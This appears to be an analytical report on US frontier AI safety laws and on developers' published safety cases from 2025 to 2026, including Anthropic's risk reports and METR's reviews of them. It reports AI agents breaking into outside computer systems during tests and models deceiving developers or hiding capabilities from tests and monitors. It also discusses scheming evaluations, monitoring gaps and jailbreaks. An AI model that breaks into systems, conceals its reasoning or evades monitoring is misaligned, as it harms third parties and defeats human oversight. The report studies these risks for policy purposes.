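These reports fall well short of a safety case. The developer must summarise its results, but does not have to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable or explain how the results support that claim. It could report that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that no outsider had tested it, and that it was now on sale, and still comply with SB 53 unless the company's own framework ruled this out.

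Under SB 53, a model used only inside the company needs no transparency report, but a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This reporting requirement goes further than the EU Code.

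The agency gets only a summary of each assessment, and the law requires it to review developers' incident reports but not these summaries. The public cannot see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, and within the agency only staff with a specific need may read them. Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of how a model could escape from a company's systems might help someone attack those systems. But it also means that the agency's staff are the only people outside the company who are likely to notice a bad assessment.

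### Keeping the statements true

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company that honestly overestimates the quality of its tests is therefore probably legally safe, as it would have been under SB 1047's rule on reasonable determinations. The ban is more useful against a company that knows its tests found a serious problem but leaves it out. To prove that, the Attorney General would usually need documents or a witness from inside the company.

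The whistleblower rules protect staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents. A company may not prevent them from reporting to the authorities or certain colleagues, or punish them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

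Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the clause that creates the fines mentions only large developers. Because "large" depends on revenue, a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few customers could train a frontier model without having to publish a framework or face the $1 million penalty.

The fine is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company it can apply to, and far less for the leading developers. Even the final text of SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines for violations that caused harm. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company would not want a court to find that it had lied about safety. Still, a fine this size would hardly determine whether a company delayed a valuable model.

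### New York and the lost ban on release

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff of AI companies, lists two main differences from California's law. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and to write more detailed frameworks.

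An earlier version of RAISE would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as would SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The final version of RAISE appears not to include this ban, since Kodama and Chen describe the act as "otherwise quite similar" to SB 53, which has no such rule.

The loss of the ban matters more than the faster reporting. Under the ban, a developer would have had to judge whether its model's risk was reasonable and defend that judgment with evidence if sued. This would have given it a good reason to write a safety case even without a duty to do so. Without the ban, it mainly has to show that it published the right documents and followed them.

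California enacted its law before New York, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability. Both states' laws were thus milder than some supporters had wanted.

The main figures in the three state laws are as follows.

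| Rule | State | Threshold, deadline or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All three | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Large developer | California | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| Start of the law | California | January 2026 |
| Start of the law | New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Changes to the framework | California | Published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Risk summaries for a new model | California | By the time of release |
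| Summaries on internal use | California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Incident reports | New York | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Illinois | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | California | $1 million per violation, for large developers |

The computing threshold covers more companies than it did when legislators wrote it into SB 1047. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a handful of models had exceeded it by mid-2026, and analysts expect about 30 models to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in these states, wherever the company is based.

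### What the Illinois auditor checks

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the state's House had passed unanimously. Its rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and whistleblowers are much the same as those in the other two states, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires one.

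The audits Illinois requires seem to be mainly about whether a company did what its framework and the law required, rather than whether its models are safe enough. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes them as "compliance audits".

If a framework promises two weeks of outside testing for each new model, a compliance auditor can check the contracts and logs and report, for example, that one model got only four days. That would be useful to know, and outsiders could rarely find it out themselves. But the company passes if every model got two weeks, even if that is far too short to find what matters. An auditor who had to judge the risk would need to ask how much time was enough, and someone would have to set that standard.

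Auditing a company's compliance with its own framework can overlap with reviewing a safety case. If a company promises in its framework to release only models whose remaining risk it has found acceptable, the auditor must at least check that it made such a finding and may ask what evidence supported it. An ambitious auditor could come quite close to reviewing a safety case this way, depending on what the company chose to promise.

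A yearly audit also comes too late to affect most releases by a company that puts out several models a year. Illinois does better than California or New York on the third of the four tests, independent review, but its audit does not meet the fourth, because it gives no one the power to refuse a release.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, calling it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country, and published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the bill passed the House. It seems plausible that OpenAI supported the bill because it was sensible, because it was easy to comply with, or both. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks and system cards, so the audit was the main new requirement.

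### California's auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent review of AI systems. Senate Bill 813, by Senator McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to examine AI systems for safety risks. Assembly Bill 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

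Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 works through liability instead. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, a review by a certified organisation is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. A company may therefore volunteer for a review, hoping it will help in court. The incentive is probably modest, because a favourable review guarantees nothing and an unfavourable one could be used as evidence against the company.

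SB 813 comes closer than the Illinois law to what proponents of safety cases meant by independent review. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom describes the organisations' job as reviewing models "for safety risks" and recommending how to address them, so they would examine the risks themselves as well as the paperwork. Neither state has a compulsory review of risk, because California's review is voluntary and Illinois's compulsory audit seems to be mostly about compliance.

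AB 1405 addresses the more basic problem that an audit is worth little if the auditor depends on the company or lacks the necessary skills. Few established organisations do this work, as Anthropic found with its Risk Reports. Together the two laws could help create the market of independent reviewers that Buhl and colleagues wanted.

Newsom's order of 18 September gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, apparently concerns the registry. According to Moses, the registry's rules for auditors start in 2029.

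### The first year under SB 53

The public has little official evidence about how well SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, but only from 1 January 2027. The data will be combined and anonymous, so the reports will give the number of incidents without identifying the companies involved.

An incident in July 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53's reporting rules. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if the deception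 shows a material increase in catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A break-in that injured nobody might meet none of these conditions. The proposals that came with Newsom's order include widening the definition to cover incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. Near misses are the best evidence available about rare disasters, and a system that requires reports only after people are hurt will collect very little of that evidence before a disaster happens.

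The deadlines are similarly limited because the 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident. Newsom's order mentions agents that had worked for months to hack other companies without anyone noticing. Whether such an incident also violated SB 53 depends largely on what safeguards the company had promised in its framework and whether it had used them.

In November, a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assessed the law for the Carnegie Endowment in *Trust but Verify*. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence now for stronger or better rules later. They call the law a critical first step and write that it will not, and should not, be the last.

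They think California must build its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. They also say that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks must be, will shape for years how the state manages risk.

The claim that California's approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies say seems generous. SB 53 lets the state receive summaries, review incident reports and sue, but gives it no specific right to test a model or demand the data behind a summary, so the state still relies more on trust than on verification.

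Scott Singer, the Carnegie report's lead writer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Cuéllar worked on both. By the time the Carnegie report came out, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, and Michael Chen, another member of the writing group, had joined the Office of Emergency Services. These ties give them unusual knowledge of the law, which is a reason to take their criticisms seriously, but they are also a reason to discount their praise a little.

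### Should disclosure come first?

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rule requiring a particular test may be useless two years later, but a duty for companies to publish and follow their own methods can adapt as those methods improve. Disclosure also lets researchers, journalists and competitors compare companies and criticise the worst.

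Supporters of light regulation also worry about the main alternative, a licensing body modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball accepts that doing nothing is unlikely to work, but he opposes such a body. He thinks the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied for one agency, and that the agency would hold too much power and face political pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He would have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims, and SB 813 takes a similar approach.

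California, New York and Illinois enacted disclosure laws in a span of about ten months, after the more demanding SB 1047 had failed. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules, finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover.

The objection is that developers still assess themselves. Under SB 53, the company picks the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and writes the summary. Moses also claims that companies' own risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important information, including cases of models going rogue. He is new to the field and gives a general impression rather than a count, so his claim alone is weak evidence. But the incentive he describes is real, and critics of self-assessment made the same point about SB 1047's positive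 safety determination.

Defenders can answer that auditors need something to audit and that verification comes next. The laws of 2026 support that sequence, but the answer is weaker on standards, because a company that writes its own test can still write an easy one, however independent the auditor. Only a limit set by someone else would fix that, as Wasil and colleagues argued in 2024.

Newsom's administration came to share much of this view. In his September order, Newsom had asked whether companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments should undergo independent verification against standards that a verification organisation finds adequate. The recommendations he had commissioned went further. Announced two months later in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that "the state, not companies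 themselves" set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom argued against leaving regulation to the companies.

These are recommendations, and some go beyond the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. A compulsory verifier who judged whether a model met a state standard would be much closer to a safety case reviewer than anyone in the present laws. The announcement does not specify whether a failed review would block a release or only lead to a fine or a recommendation, which the fourth test depends on.

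The argument over sequence also depends on how quickly AI improves. If it improves slowly enough, a few years of reports will let legislators write better rules. If not, the delay is harmful. Moses points out that a California bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent or the state uses its budget or emergency powers. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin.

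## The safety arguments developers have published, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, developers began to publish documents that report test results and also argue that particular models are safe. Few have "safety case" in the title, but several are safety cases in practice, and outsiders have reviewed some of them closely. The reviewers have mostly agreed that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but have been less impressed by the arguments for that conclusion.

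### Arguing that a model cannot scheme

Google DeepMind made an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company argued in 2025 that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming. Stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get round it, and situational awareness is the model's understanding of what it is, where it is running and how people are using it.

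Phuong and colleagues wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argued that a model failing these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the frontier models they tested did well enough to worry them.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google models, makes this inability argument very briefly. Its top claim is that "the risk of severe harm is low", because the models have limited situational awareness. An outside group also tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by giving it goals that it could reach only through deception, scheming or sabotage. The testers found it about as good at scheming as other models, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. They thought it might do minor harm, for instance by gaming the metric for a task. Nothing in the published summary suggests that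 Google DeepMind asked them to review the inability argument itself.

The argument needs only one of the two abilities to be missing, because a model that lacks either is harmless in this respect. It is also fairly robust against deliberate underperformance, since a model with little situational awareness would have trouble recognising a test. But a developer that relies on one missing ability can no longer make the argument once a new model acquires it.

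In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro almost always solved three of the situational awareness tasks, which no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth ability was about the same as before. The argument made for Gemini 2.5 was therefore weaker for Gemini 3 Pro, and the case for the newer model had to rest more on its limited stealth. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework includes periodic assessments of models that might seriously undermine human control, which looks like preparation for models that have both abilities.

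### When inability is in doubt

Anthropic had to give up an inability argument when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards under its 2024 policy, so Opus 4 became the first model released under ASL-3 protections.

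Later arguments relied on safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make models "harder to use for catastrophic harm" and to protect the weights from theft. In a companion document, Anthropic identifies universal jailbreaks as the most worrying attack. One set of classifiers, models that sort content into permitted and forbidden, blocks dangerous exchanges as they happen. More powerful classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic can exempt some users from the blocking classifiers after vetting them. It also pays outsiders bounties for reporting jailbreaks, which it then tries to fix.

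Anthropic could not show that the model was below the threshold, so people got a more restricted model than they otherwise would have. This is the clearest example so far of a missing safety argument changing a decision.

The safeguards argument was later weakened when Anthropic disclosed, in August 2026, a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, describes the result as a quiet retroactive downgrade of Anthropic's assessment for known chemical and biological weapons. A red team can test how well a classifier works when it is running, but the safety argument also needs evidence that the classifier is running everywhere it should be.

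In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and took much the same approach as Anthropic. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm. The argument again depended on safeguards, including a fast classifier that flagged biology content and a slower reasoning model that judged whether the content was dangerous.

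Just over a year later, OpenAI had the same difficulty at its highest level of danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had delayed a valuable product because an inability argument failed, as proponents of safety cases wanted developers to do.

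OpenAI released the system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. David Robinson, who led the writing of the card and of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch, later resigned. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the companies building AI are not "being nearly careful enough" and that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture. Robinson knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI produced these documents, and he did not think that producing them was enough, though his resignation does not show that any figure in the card is wrong.

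An OpenAI system card is an awkward place for a safety argument because much of the reasoning is in the company's framework instead. A reader who wants to dispute the conclusion must first work out which results the company relied on.

### The sabotage reports

Anthropic's reports on sabotage are much closer to the traditional form. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its policy. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concludes that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

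Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence for the pilot on 20 August, finished the text on 26 October and published it two days later, when Opus 4 had been on the market for about five months. The company said the report was "not currently load-bearing" because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold, so its policy would not have required any action if the argument had failed.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot sabotage risk report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that the reviewers saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could check what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with the report's conclusion. Anthropic also claimed in the report that its assessment would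 hold for future models within a defined scope, an attempt to specify in advance when the argument would stop applying.

Anthropic wrote a second report in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and published it shortly after the model's launch. The company said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It also said that its technical employees could read the full text and that it would ask every reviewer whether the redactions were appropriate.

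METR assessed the 11 February version of this report and then a revised version it received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in some places. The review led to a better document, but the model was already in use.

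Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under its new policy, put the sabotage argument alongside three others and gave each a rating:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with important access | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
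| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The sabotage argument in this report includes four claims about the model. Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training give little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests before release found no coherent dangerous goals, although the model misbehaved in particular contexts. The model was not capable of undermining those tests. It also had limited ability to work things out without writing down its reasoning, and to carry out long software tasks. Anthropic then adds monitoring and security to the argument, and considers eight specific ways sabotage could happen, such as poisoning a later model's training data.

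Much of Anthropic's safety argument for Opus 4.6 depends on the model being unreliable. Anthropic writes that it would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything closely, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 fell between these cases. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, but it was reliable only at a smaller set of simpler ones, and Anthropic already used it in some settings without a human operator. This kind of argument gets weaker with each release as models become more reliable, even if nobody finds a fault in it.

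Anthropic also concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. This conclusion mattered little because all four risks were rated low. If a future risk were rated high, it would matter a great deal, and Anthropic would be judging the value to society of its own survival.

### Right answer, inadequate argument

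METR most sharply criticized the section on automated research. The danger is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries, or to let models with dangerous goals do great damage. Anthropic's top claim was that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model.

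METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and criticized the overall argument for not considering that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

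METR concluded that the rating was right but that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field.

Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the report. Months of public use showed that the model was not automating whole fields, but a dangerous model would have had those same months to do so. A regulator deciding before release would have had to reject the argument or accept it on trust.

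METR did not publish the review until 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR states in the updated version that its review does not apply to that model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and acknowledged that the company would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risk low. The evidence included checks on the training process and tests of whether the model could keep secrets, reason invisibly, and act carefully and decisively. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of one safeguard to say that it had red-teamed "one key component" of a system that monitored training, rather than the full system.

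In the update, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not have "any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", and argued that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood Research criticised that assessment but did not think its reliability was critical yet, because models at this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Like METR, Redwood doubted the written argument but accepted its conclusion because of what it already believed about the models. That is a sensible way to reach a belief, but it means the written arguments did little to persuade either critic. The Nimrod safety case also started from a conclusion that seemed obvious. As models improve, people will become less confident that they are too weak to do serious harm, and the documents will then have to persuade readers who do not already agree.

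### The August 2026 argument, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and contains the most fully structured argument of these documents. Its first chapter covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", previously called sabotage. The main models are Mythos 5, which only a small group of trusted partners could use, and an internal model called Model 2.

Anthropic defines misalignment broadly, as any computation inside a model that could influence the output and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). The definition includes such computations even when the output looks harmless, but excludes honest mistakes and careless work.

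The report divides the risk among three kinds of misalignment: kinds already known, unknown kinds that are pervasive, and unknown kinds that depend on context. A pervasive kind affects so many situations that training or testing would be expected to reveal it. A context-dependent kind appears under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists (*p*), times the harm expected if it does (*h*), times the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent (*u*). The total is

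R = Σ p × h × u

over the three kinds. Eight claims then support the overall rating. The table gives them in Anthropic's words, shortened in a few places.

| Claim | Main support | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **1. "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (carries the most weight)** | Poor results in tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action | A model with such capabilities might conceal them during tests |
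| 2. "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" | The misbehaviour seen so far does not seem systematic or aimed at a hidden goal | The pattern may be less reassuring than it looks |
| 3. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" | Earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the actual training process, and an alignment assessment | Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested |
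| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment "is low" | Mostly experience | Testers can easily miss it |
| 5. Harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "is likely to be mitigated" | Monitoring, code review and sealed-off computing environments | Monitoring may miss what matters |
| 6. Harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | The same safeguards, with help from Claim 1 | Whatever hid it from testers may also hide it from monitors |
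| 7. "Threat modeling is sufficient" | Analysis of eight pathways to harm | The harm may come by another route |
| 8. "Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low" | A separate assessment | Someone might tamper with training in an unexpected way |

Claim 1 is the most important because so many of the others depend on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic itself accepts that many of the other claims would fail if models did have strong covert capabilities.

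The formula shows why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, that it would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time if nothing stopped it, and that safeguards would prevent half of those catastrophes. The risk from this source is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. Now suppose the developer has wrongly claimed that the model is bad at concealment. That one mistake changes two of the three factors. The tests are weaker evidence of alignment, so the chance of misalignment rises to, say, 5%. Monitoring is also less effective, so safeguards prevent only 10% of the catastrophes. The risk becomes 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.45%, nine times as high.

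The same problem affects the support for Claim 3. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence, describes each as making pervasive misalignment either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". This conclusion is reasonable if the lines of evidence would fail for different reasons. But if the model could hide its goals from testers, the alignment assessment would be weaker evidence, and if its predecessors could do so too, so would their good record.

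The chapter's first listed limitation is that Anthropic may have underestimated covert capabilities. Other limitations are that models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, though he is sceptical about some of the evidence. He agrees that pervasive misalignment would probably have become obvious. He rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that had escaped detection would probably have escaped containment too. This objection seems right, because although Anthropic says only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", even that requires a reason to think the monitors would succeed where every test had failed.

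He also rejects Claim 7. A developer that prepares for eight listed dangers learns little about a ninth, unless it holds some of the eight back as a surprise test of its general defences. He thinks the threat model focuses too much on intentional harm, because a model that pursues an ordinary task by bad means can also do serious damage as a side effect. Excluding honest mistakes makes the problem easier to analyse, but those mistakes can still harm people.

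Anthropic also had Claude review the chapter. According to Mowshowitz, that review raised a concern, which he shares, that training may have improved the model's results on Anthropic's alignment measures without improving its alignment to the same degree. Having such a criticism in print is useful, but review by Claude has the same weakness as Clymer and colleagues' deference arguments.

### What happened to the ratings

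In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

As Mowshowitz recounts the argument, the eight claims imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic's new rating is "low", out of caution. He approves, and most engineers would too, because a surprise is a reason to trust one's model of the system less. But the choice shows that Anthropic set the rating by judgement after making the argument, and that it did not fully trust the argument.

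The incidents bear most directly on the claim that monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth break-in among them. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The larger search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

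That result is reassuring about break-ins of this kind, but less so about monitoring in general, because Anthropic knew by then what to look for. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be confident of noticing a misbehaving model, given that it noticed these break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's system. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew this when Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk in February and METR reviewed the argument in March. The rating may still have been correct. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a break-in under those conditions is different from the long-term scheming that the sabotage report was mainly about. But the evidence was incomplete, and no reviewer of the document could have discovered the gap.

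The verbal ratings are hard to compare over time. In the June system card for Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version, Fable 5, Anthropic said that alignment risk "remains" low. In the card for their successors, it says the risk is now "low rather than very low". Anthropic cannot have meant the same thing by "low" in both cards. Readers also cannot tell from the wording whether Anthropic thinks the risk has grown by a tenth or tenfold. The numerical limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed would have avoided this problem, even if the numbers were rough.

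Anthropic's inability claims also became weaker as its models improved. In February, it described Opus 4.6 as "far from" fully automating the work needed for research in key fields. By August, it rated the risk from automated research as low rather than very low. Axios reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models.

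Other measures gave conflicting results on how far the newest model had advanced. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month's progress. Anthropic was running out of tests that its models clearly failed, which an inability argument requires.

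The August report also changed the wording of two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable, but he worries that the second threshold now considers only whether a model can replace scarce human expertise and ignores other ways it could help. A developer can have good reasons to redefine a threshold when a model gets close to it, because that is when people learn what the old definition left unclear, but that is also when the developer benefits most from a more lenient definition.

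The August report does not appear to have changed any decision. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release. The company was already using Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and other work. After the report, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Under the company's policy, a higher rating for misalignment had no automatic consequence, and there is no sign that the rating had a large effect in practice.

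### What reviewers could see and say

METR published its review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. METR's reviewers had received additional material for the Opus 4.6 report and for the section on automated research. The review of this chapter, whose rating had just gone up, therefore had less evidence behind it than its predecessors.

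Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low, the same combination as in May.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, since reviewers may soften a criticism to make sure it is published. METR's willingness to call the February evidence inadequate suggests that this did not happen much here, but readers have to take that partly on trust. They also would not learn of a review a company blocked unless somebody leaked it.

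METR's terms with Anthropic improved in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the contents.

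Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a trial review of the chemical and biological part of the February report. In October it was reviewing the same part of the August report. SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access. Evaluators at that level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

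Experts quoted by Reuters were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have made a review somewhat more independent by requesting it, but Mowshowitz reports that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. Giving outside reviewers more access is probably the most promising change in this period, because someone who could look through internal records might have found the January break-in, while no one could have found it by reading a finished document.

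### The four tests applied

"Partly" in the third column usually means that outsiders tested the model or reviewed only part of the argument. A document passes the last column only if the company would have had to restrict the model had the argument failed. The person who enforces that requirement may work for the company. The documents with the strongest arguments and review are among the weakest in this column. The pilot sabotage report had the closest outside scrutiny but could not have changed any decision, while the ASL-3 report determined how Anthropic released a model.

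| Document | Claims acceptable risk? | Argues from evidence? | Independent review? | Binds a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 argument on scheming, 2025 | Yes, a low risk of severe harm | Yes, briefly | Partly; outsiders tested the model | No; its framework asks for a safety case only above a threshold |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report, May 2025 | Yes, by claiming that the safeguards meet the standard | Yes | Partly; the policy provided for outside comments | Yes, within the company |
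| Anthropic, pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by METR, after release | No; a trial run |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, twice by METR, after release | No; Anthropic had found the model below the threshold |
| Anthropic, February 2026 Risk Report | Yes | Yes, but METR found one section inadequate | Partly; METR and SecureBio reviewed sections | Weakly; executives approve it but need not act on a high risk |
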